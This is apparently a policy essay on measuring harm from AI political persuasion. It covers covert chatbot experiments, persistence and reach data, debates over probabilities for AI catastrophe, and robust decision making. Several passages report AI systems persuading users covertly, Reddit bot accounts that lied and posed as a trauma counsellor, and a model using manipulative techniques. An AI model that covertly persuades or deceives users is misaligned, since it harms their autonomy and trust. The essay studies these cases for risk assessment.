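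Dividing every experimental result by 21 would not reliably give the effect in the real world, because the ratio of 21 to 1 depends partly on the choice of a yes-or-no question, which counts a small move from neutral to support as a whole vote. On the study's main measure, a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 100, the open conversation moved people by about 12 points, close to the 13 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The covert chatbot moved them by about 1.2 points, which makes the ratio about 10 to 1. Both ratios are also imprecise, because the covert effect was small enough to be hard to distinguish from zero.

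The ratio also combines several factors that the chain treats separately. Only about half of the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the chatbot affected nobody else, it moved those people by about 2.4 points. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of two, and the remaining factor of five must come from other differences, such as shorter messages and the time between a message and the final survey. Among people whose chatbot had an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect was about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation, though these people were not randomly selected. An assessor who divided by 21, or by ten, and then allowed separately for reach and fading would count reach and fading twice.

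Finally, the ratio describes only one way of using a model. Some conditions favoured the covert chatbot, since few people have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But it was also limited by instructions to be restrained, and nobody had trained the underlying models to be more persuasive. A campaign that texts voters openly, or a user who asks a chatbot how to vote, would combine reach and effect differently.

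A company that tried harder to persuade people might also lose users. Even with this restrained approach, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 rated the same policies once more, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They also offered the people from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

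More of the effect remains over shorter periods. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which a chatbot encouraged a more positive view of social media, and about 60% of the effect was still present after three weeks.

These results narrow the invented chain. Its ranges for the shift per exposure and persistence together allowed a lasting shift of 0.1 to 10 points, a hundredfold range. The follow-up interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points is about an eightfold range. If the other four factors keep their tenfold ranges, the highest estimate of harm is now about 80,000 times the lowest instead of a million times, which still allows an assessor to reach almost any conclusion.

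The largest gap in research on persistence is the effect of repeated conversations. Small effects could build up over years if each conversation adds to what remains of the last one, or level off quickly if people stop responding to arguments they have already heard. In the covert experiment, weekly surveys showed no growing effect, but the average user had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, which is too few to tell these possibilities apart.

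### How many people AI reaches, and what is visible so far

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, gives estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information that range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is asked. These conversations are a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

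People can ask a chatbot about an election without receiving propaganda. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 users ask ChatGPT questions from their own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, which would tend to reinforce existing views.

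These figures describe chatbots that nobody is known to have set up to persuade. It is harder to establish how many people deliberate campaigns reach. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 midterms experimented with AI texting, sometimes to persuade. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, studied images that people in Uttar Pradesh had shared on WhatsApp around India's 2024 election. They found that only about 1.1% were made by AI, which is a lower bound, and most of those were harmless, such as greetings and religious pictures. This shows that people don't necessarily use a new tool for the purpose observers fear, although the study covers an older technology and a different medium.

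In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to models that out-persuade experts, we should be able to see the results, and finds no evidence of them. Simon suggests the effects might be small because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them in a conversation. DiResta (2026) is more cautious in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, arguing that AI can make foreign influence campaigns larger and better, but that it remains an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion at all.

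Experiments may also understate what models can do, because ethical rules prevent most of them from testing deception. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated its written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly used it to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it reached the 98th percentile. The two tests measured different things, since the first used ratings of quality and the second counted actual changes of mind. But the Reddit accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor.

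Even so, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch places current AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes holding people's attention and building relationships.

Tadepalli's conclusion that experimental persuasion does not carry over to the real world goes further than the evidence allows. A typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would not reveal a one-point shift. Large effects from rival campaigns could also cancel each other out. The lack of visible effects is good evidence that the way people have used AI so far has not dramatically changed public opinion, but it is much weaker evidence about small effects or about what would happen if someone used a model more aggressively.

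### Whether opinions spread from person to person

The experiments above surveyed only people who had talked to an AI model, so they don't estimate how far its influence spreads to those people's friends and families. Researchers can simulate this spread with an agent-based model, a computer program that represents each person as a simple "agent". The modeller supplies everyone's starting opinion, a network of who talks to whom, a rule for how people change their opinions when they talk, and an outside influence, such as a chatbot, that reaches some of them. The program applies the rule repeatedly and outputs how opinion changes over time across the whole population.

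The choice of rule can determine whether social influence increases or reduces a chatbot's total effect. Suppose a chatbot moves a woman 10 points away from an opinion that she shares with five friends. Under one rule, each friend then moves halfway towards her, a shift of 5 points each. The total shift is 10 + 25 = 35 points, and social spread is 3.5. Under another rule, the friends don't move and she goes halfway back to their opinion. The total shift is 5 points, and social spread is 0.5.

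In both cases, she ends up 5 points away from her friends. The results of a survey that recorded only how closely friends agree would fit both rules equally well, even though one rule more than triples the chatbot's effect and the other halves it.

Some newer simulations use a language model to play each person. Researchers give the model details about the person, such as age, job and past vote, along with the posts or arguments the person is supposed to have seen. The model writes replies and answers survey questions, and the researchers combine the answers into an estimate of public opinion. They no longer have to write down a rule for how people change their minds, but they also can't inspect the rule the model implicitly uses.

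Modellers can check either kind of simulation by testing whether it reproduces past surveys or elections. For a language model, a match may only mean that the results were in its training data. Even a simulation that reproduces results it wasn't trained on is based on data from a time when nobody could hold millions of persuasive conversations at once. Its predictions could fail if, for example, most of a person's friends were talking to the same chatbot.

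In two of the studies above, simulated conversations only partly matched what happened with real people. Before the covert part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues collected users' real conversations and replayed them with the persuasive instructions in place, to predict who would receive the most arguments about basic income. The third of users with the highest predicted exposure later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, but their opinions did not change more than the lowest third's. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative techniques more often with them than with real people.

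A direct test of social spread would randomly assign AI conversations to some members of existing friend groups, then survey the other members. This would show who moves towards whom, which is where the two rules differ.

Messages can also spread without changing anyone's opinion. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian influence operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University traced invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. A causal chain that begins with a shift in opinion leaves out this influence.

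### Harm, and links between the factors

Researchers have not measured how much a given shift in opinion harms a society, partly because it would be unethical to cause serious harm in an experiment. The harm would also vary greatly from case to case. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by two percentage points, which can reverse a very close result but not a landslide. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the effect depends on what AI persuasion replaces, which may itself be misleading campaign material.

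There is also little evidence on whether the factors rise and fall together. In the invented chain, the answer made the difference between a 1% and a 23% chance of severe harm. In the covert experiment, users who already trusted the chatbot shifted their views nearly three times as much as those who didn't. We would expect this if trust drives several factors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. If so, the people who give the model the most chances to persuade them would be the least likely to change their minds.

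| Factor | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Partly measured | How many people deliberate AI campaigns reach |
| Shift per exposure | Measured for text conversations with paid volunteers | Deception, speech and video, and people who would not volunteer |
| Share that survives outside experiments | Partly measured | Any issue other than basic income, and less restrained persuasion |
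| Persistence | Partly measured | Whether repeated conversations add up |
| Social spread | Unmeasured | Any experiment that also surveys friends and family |
| Harm per unit of shift | Unmeasured | An agreed way to value a change in public opinion |
| Links between the factors | Unmeasured | Whether trust in AI raises several factors at once |

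## Arguments for giving no probabilities to scenarios

An assessor can calculate *q*, the probability of the severe scenario in the regulator's example, by guessing at the unmeasured factors in the persuasion chain. Some scholars think a government should not act on a number based on such guesses.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in detail that public policy should not use probability estimates of existential risk, mainly the risk that AI causes human extinction. They accept that people can in principle assign a probability to a unique event, and they don't object to forecasting for research or to help private companies. Much of their argument applies to any harm without a track record, but some of it applies only partly to persuasion.

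### No comparable cases and no tested theory

Their central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases of the same kind or with a reliable theory.
2. Extinction caused by AI has neither.
3. Any probability for it is therefore a guess, whoever makes it.

Forecasters estimate probabilities from a set of past cases, called a reference class. They always have to choose one, but for car accidents the choice matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. For asteroids, scientists combine past cases with theory to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones that would darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. We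 can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may include nothing close in scale to the event being estimated. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern, to estimate the chance of an attack that kills everyone. Extending the pattern that far gave a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the pattern holds in the data over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation assumes it holds over a further ten-millionfold range. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

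Breaking an event into steps doesn't supply the missing theory either. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had to survive six stages and had a 50% chance at each. As titotal points out, Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

The second premise is only partly true of persuasion. Experiments provide a reference class for the first steps from persuasive ability to harm, but an assessor has only loose comparisons for the effect on a country's politics, so *q* remains unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting AI's economic, social and political effects, though they warn that these effects are hard to define and measure.

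Forecasters reply that an event can look unique and still be predictable to some degree. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting has been shown to work in geopolitics, but argue that training cannot produce good forecasts without useful evidence. In early 2022, forecasters had fresh news every day. The equivalent for AI persuasion would be regular data on how much campaigns spend on AI and how many voters it reaches, but nobody publishes most of it.

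### Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Well-informed people often give very different probabilities even after comparing their reasons, which suggests that the probabilities do not rest on shared evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers mostly reflect how much different groups worry about AI.

Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other threats and the rest "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median forecast for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The medians for lesser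 catastrophes were proportionally closer, at 20% and 9%.

Later surveys have added to the spread of estimates. In 2023 researchers asked AI specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with a Harvard audience's answers to an adapted version of the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers about the risk.

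Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study. One of the study's 24 risks, "dangerous capabilities", groups persuasion and manipulation with capabilities such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
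| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Median about 50% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 10% |
| Experts on AI risk, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

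Part of this spread comes from differences between the questions. Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic anything from a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion to the global collapse of democracy. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave catastrophes by 2030 a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35%, but those catastrophes were defined as far worse, with about 800 million deaths in one case. The 21.5% also has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so its apparent precision is not evidence that such experts are right. The experts surveyed disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and no one can tell how much of the 21.5% came from persuasion.

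Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience is an example, since people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it. The form of the answer can matter even more. titotal reports a survey in which members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The researchers then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. At least one of these medians must be wrong by a huge factor, and neither came from new evidence about AI.

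Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists published estimates from 0% to almost 100%, and describes research that found two camps among experts. One camp sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that they can't. An average of the two camps' estimates fits neither view. The same problem would arise from averaging the estimates of analysts who think rival AI campaigns will cancel out and analysts who think their effects will accumulate.

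Estimates can still be useful when forecasters disagree. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Taking the median helps when people make different mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake they share. The agreement of 241 language models is therefore weak evidence, because developers train them on much of the same text.

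The groups' forecasts have converged on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that in April and May 2026, AI experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be about as important as electricity by 2040, and superforecasters gave 34%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found soon afterwards that both groups consider a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. Neither result concerns extinction, the question on which the groups differed most.

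How much disagreement matters depends on the decision. If two analysts put *q* at 0.25% and 12%, the quartiles of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament, the first should choose no limit and the second the staged limit, because the break-even point is about 2.3%.

### Whether anyone can check a forecaster's skill at rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy gives us no reason to believe their probability for a rare catastrophe. Past accuracy might justify trust in other forecasts, even ones the forecaster can't explain, but a good record on ordinary events doesn't show whether someone greatly overestimates rare ones.

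They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even on those events F's average advantage is small. Over all events, the advantage is on the order of 0.01², or one part in ten thousand, and chance variation in which events happen affects the scores far more. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to show the advantage, or about a trillion with the Brier score,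 which squares the forecaster's error. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events from a forecaster's record.

These figures assume that F and G forecast different sets of events. F may therefore score worse simply because more of its ordinary forecasts turned out badly. The estimate also leaves out constant factors, and including them raises the first figure to about two billion.

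In a real tournament everyone answers the same questions. F and G then give identical answers to 99% of them and get identical scores, so luck on those questions cancels out. Write ε for G's floor of 1% and *p* for the true probability of an event below it. F's expected advantage on that event is:

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

Suppose *p* is 0.5%. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about 0.005 points on G. If it does, F loses about 0.69. The loss is rare enough for F to come out ahead by about 0.0015 on average. When *p* is spread evenly between 0 and ε, the average advantage per rare event is about ε/4, and the variance of the advantage is also about ε/4. Over *N* such events, F's expected lead is *N*ε/4, with a standard deviation of √(*N*ε/4). If the total follows a normal distribution, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

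*N*ε/4 = 1.645 × √(*N*ε/4), which gives *N* = 4 × 1.645² / ε ≈ 1,080

So if every question has a true probability below 1%, about 1,080 shared questions are enough. If the questions cover the whole range from 0 to 1, only one in a hundred has a probability that low, and F and G need about 108,000. The normal approximation gives slightly too low a number, because only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 1,400 questions with probabilities below 1%, or 140,000 across the whole range.

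The corrected numbers are far smaller than a hundred million, so the claim that nobody could ever detect the habit is wrong. The habit is still hard to detect when the probabilities are very small, because the number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. If G's floor were 1 in 10,000 and every true probability lay below it, F would need about 108,000 shared questions, far more than any tournament includes.

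Larger errors are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who puts extinction at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose both gave these figures for 300 independent events and none happened. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of no events would be about 5%, so the record would already count heavily against those forecasts. For the regulator, the relevant values of *q* are a few per cent. If the true probability of a type of event is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 5% after 200 shared questions.

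The difficulty is finding 200 suitable questions about persuasion. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a covert AI campaign swings each of many elections, but someone would then have to establish whether a campaign had changed each result, which is hard to do even for one election. The lack of comparable cases, more than the statistics of scoring, prevents anyone from checking the forecasts.

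Results from the 2022 tournament also suggest that skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to distant catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on forecasts of distant catastrophes comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

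Narayanan and Kapoor advised that, if forecasters are given any weight, superforecasters should get more than AI experts. Following this advice on AI progress would have been a mistake. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also worried that the skills of good general forecasters may not extend to technical questions about AI.

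Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and under the logarithmic score, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is unlimited. They add that this score rewards uncertain forecasters for reporting the mean of the values they consider possible, when the median may be closer to what they believe. If someone thinks a risk lies between 0.01% and 10%, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 0.3% and the mean about 1.4%. But calculating expected loss requires the mean, so reporting it does not inflate the result.

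### Outcomes that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem: some of the worst events from advanced AI may be ones that no analyst has imagined. Probability theory assigns numbers to a set of described, non-overlapping events, so any list of probabilities would be incomplete, and more data on the listed events could not fix this. This goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, in which people can at least name the outcomes.

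Some who argue against giving probabilities contrast AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug might damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, and is unsure only how often the drug will cause it. But it took more than a century to develop the definitions, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent of a liver test for a society under the influence of persuasive AI.

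Mathematically, an incomplete list does not rule out probabilities. An analyst can add a category for everything else, as Kaplan and Garrick did for reactors, and by definition it doesn't overlap with the rest. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) did this for global catastrophes. After trying to list everything that could go wrong, its members gave one of their highest probabilities to things they had probably not thought of. One member was troubled by this and commented that Bayesian reasoning breaks down without the right categories.

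The main problem with this extra line is that nobody knows what loss to write in it. In the regulator's example, that loss matters only if it differs between policies. If *q* is 5%, the expected cost of the staged limit is 8.5 units lower than that of no limit. If we moved 10 percentage points of probability from the mild scenario to an unlisted one, the staged limit would remain the better choice unless it cost over 95 units more than no limit in the unlisted scenario. That could happen, for example if a limit on persuasion disabled a defence against some unforeseen threat, but a vague sense that something is missing is no reason to prefer either policy.

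Carpenter and colleagues still want probabilities, so they propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The teams would repeat the exercise, gradually imagining events that nobody had considered. The idea comes from the US government, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind speed and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. A similar story about persuasion might specify a country, an election, a number of fake accounts and a model. The exercise would reveal missing scenarios, but the underwriters would still have no past losses on which to base their probabilities.

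### Numbers that a state cannot justify

Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People can reasonably reject a subjective probability, because the forecaster has no method to show them. They conclude that the state should not restrict people because of such a probability, especially when the restriction mainly burdens some people, such as those who benefit from freely available AI models.

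This counts heavily against a regulator that caps persuasiveness because the average answer in a survey was 21.5%. It counts less against one that can publish every step, as in the persuasion chain, because companies and citizens can then dispute each factor. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that difference. They ask forecasters to explain their evidence and methods, and tell policymakers to ignore surveys that only combine researchers' opinions.

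A government that avoids numbers and calls a risk "negligible" is still making a forecast, but in a word that people interpret very differently. If it gives a number, others can at least see how its view changes as evidence arrives and hold it to account later. Policymakers may learn more from the events that forecasters treat as warning signs than from the headline probability.

Refusing to set a limit can also harm people who reject the reasons for refusing, in this case voters targeted by a covert campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they leave aside how forecasters might underestimate the risk. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty can support restrictions as well as count against them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about probability themselves when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential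 risk.

Some of these disputes may be misunderstandings about what a stated probability includes. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Ngo (2023) distinguishes two ways of reporting probabilities. Under "inside view norms", people report what their own picture of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for flaws and gaps in that picture that they can't identify. A person who can imagine no plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might put the probability of cooperation at "almost zero" under inside view norms and 20% under Knightian norms.

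When one person says that the probability of disaster is 90%, another often replies that nobody can predict the future that well, and they end up arguing about confidence instead of AI. Ngo advises people to describe their reasoning, for instance by saying that they see very few paths to a good outcome, or to state that their figure leaves out the usual allowance for the unknown. An analyst of persuasion could likewise say "my model implies 23% if trust in AI drives every factor" rather than "the risk is 23%".

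Ngo argues that the allowance for the unknown is reasonable because the question may be wrong. For example, someone in 1823 guessing which science would be moving fastest in 2023 would not have had the concept of computer science. A person can judge how large the allowance should be from the kind of evidence behind a view, such as how many successful predictions the view has produced. Ngo suggests that the clearest way to report a belief would be to divide it into three parts, for true, false and Knightian uncertainty. This division resembles the theory of belief functions.

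Such an allowance can also mislead. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and gives 5% to a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years because anything lower would seem overconfident, while the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A reader of Ngo's post noted that doubts about a pessimistic model are reassuring only if there is some other reason for optimism.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

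Climate scientists also argued about whether to give probabilities to scenarios in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It did not say how likely any of them was. In 2001 it used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100, again without saying which part of the range was more likely.

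The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know whether warming of 5 °C was a serious prospect or a remote one, and that if experts did not tell them, they would make their own guesses with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences come from measurements and repeated experiments, while future emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They also argued that the scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures.

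Later in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely in a paper in *Science*, and obtained a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that many studies presented a scenario with extremely high emissions as "business as usual". Both cases support Schneider's prediction that users would weight the scenarios themselves. They don't refute Grübler and Nakicenovic, since Wigley and Raper only assumed that the scenarios were equally likely.

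The IPCC later combined parts of both positions. It gives likelihoods for warming under a particular scenario, using terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. It gives no numerical probabilities to the scenarios themselves, although its 2021 report said that the highest emissions had become unlikely. That report gave a likely range of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, without giving a probability, that a rise of nearly 2 metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

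An assessment of AI persuasion could make a similar division. It could treat the number of campaigns that adopt AI as a scenario, because that number depends on decisions by parties, companies and regulators. It could then give a probability for the lasting shift in opinion if a given number of voters talk to a model. This approach would suit the measured factors in the chain but not social spread, which is hard to predict because measurements are lacking, not because people are free to choose.

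The comparison is also imperfect because climate scientists can describe fairly clearly what happens without climate policy. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, since companies make their models more controllable as a normal part of improving the product. Similarly, a company might hold back a pushy chatbot because users dislike it. The value of *q* with no limit therefore depends on how much restraint companies would show anyway.

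### Distrusting, withholding and refusing to use a number

A person can distrust a probability, decline to publish it or refuse to base a decision on it. Each needs its own justification, but people often treat the arguments for giving no probabilities as if they all led to one conclusion.

The lack of comparable cases, the wide disagreement and the difficulty of checking forecasters all justify distrusting a single estimate of *q*. A regulator can still work with a range, as long as it contains no break-even point between policies.

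The case for withholding a probability depends on how the audience would understand it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Ngo advises against reporting credences on their own to people who may interpret them differently, but does not tell anyone to stop forming them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject these probabilities as a basis for policy, but don't ask forecasters to stop publishing them. The climate dispute shows that withholding probabilities may lead readers to supply worse ones of their own.

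Refusing to use probabilities at all is the most demanding position, because the regulator still has to choose and needs another rule for doing so. Sunstein warns that the tempting alternative of eliminating the worst case has serious problems too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

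In the regulator's example, neither limit passes their test. When effects fade outside experiments, the staged limit costs 10 units and the strict cap costs 60, while having no limit costs nothing. The test therefore favours having no limit, however bad the severe scenario might be. Someone minimising expected cost would choose this only if *q* were below about 2.3%, and Bayesians argue that any consistent way of choosing implies such a probability. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether a policy should do more good than harm if the risk is high. No policy in the table is best both when the effects fade and when they spread, so a regulator who refuses to weigh the scenarios by probability needs another way to trade a loss in one against a loss in the other.

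## How robust decision making compares policies without probabilities

Robust decision making compares policies by looking for the circumstances in which each one goes wrong, so a regulator can use it without putting a probability on the severe scenario. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, work out what the bad results have in common, and change the policy to avoid them. They don't have to agree on any probabilities before they start.

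Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making in the 1990s, and planners have used it mostly for water and climate. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The US government and seven states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable, and Costa Rica used it to evaluate its commitments under the Paris climate agreement.

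*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the more usual approach "predict-then-act". Experts settle on a best estimate of the future and then recommend the policy that works best if that estimate is right. Disagreement about the estimate leaves the parties arguing about forecasts instead of policies, and the policy may fail if the agreed estimate is wrong. In robust decision making, analysts start from a proposed policy and ask what would have to be true for another one to be better.

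### Listing what could vary

The parties to the decision first draw up four lists: the uncertainties they can't control, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that connect policies to results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. For AI persuasion, the policies could be the regulator's three options. The relationships would include how conversations lead to harm and how friends and rival campaigns respond. The measures could be harm to society and lost benefits, recorded separately because people may disagree about how to weigh them.

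The list of uncertainties might look like this. The range in the second row comes from a follow-up of paid volunteers, and the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Range to try |
|---|---|
| People who talk to a persuasive model | 1 million to 10 million |
| Shift that remains after several months | 0.4 to 3.3 points |
| Effect of repeated conversations | Levels off at once, or adds up fully |
| Social spread | 0.5 to 5 |
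| Share of the shift that rival campaigns cancel | 0% to 90% |
| Harm per person shifted by one point | £1 to £10 |
| Benefits lost under a strict cap | Half to double the best estimate |
| Time before a regulator notices the harm | 1 to 10 months |

Analysts can vary a model's relationships as well as its numbers. They could assume in some runs that a person who changes her mind persuades her friends to do the same, and in others that her friends persuade her to change it back. Climate researchers do something similar when they disagree about how the economy and the climate affect each other. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across several structurally different models without assigning them probabilities. Averaging the models would have hidden the futures in which a policy did badly.

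Using a simulation this way is called exploratory modelling. Each run shows what would follow from one set of assumptions, and nobody has to believe it is a forecast. Analysts learn from the pattern across all the runs. This suits persuasion, where nobody could validate a model of the whole process, but no run will include a mechanism that every version of the simulation leaves out.

### Running the model and scoring the policies

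Trying every combination of input values soon becomes impractical. With three values for each of the eight inputs, there are 6,561 futures, so testing three policies takes 19,683 runs. With ten values each, there are 100 million futures. Analysts therefore usually take a sample that spreads the runs evenly over the range of each input.

Analysts can score a run in two ways. They can set a minimum standard and record whether the policy meets it, which is called satisficing. Or they can calculate regret, the difference between the policy's losses and those of the best policy for that future. Regret is useful when some futures are bad under every policy, because it excludes losses that no alternative would have avoided.

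The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Californian water agency, used the first kind of score. In 2005 it adopted a 25-year plan that relied on pumping more groundwater and recycling much more water, but did not account for climate change. According to Lempert and colleagues' summary, RAND tested the plan in 200 futures with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

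A very small simulation shows how this would work for persuasion. Suppose an unrestricted AI model causes *h* units of harm a month for 40 months, and a regulator with a staged limit needs *d* months to notice the harm and stop it. The costs are then:

- no limit: 40*h*
- staged limit: 10 + *h* × *d*
- strict cap: 60

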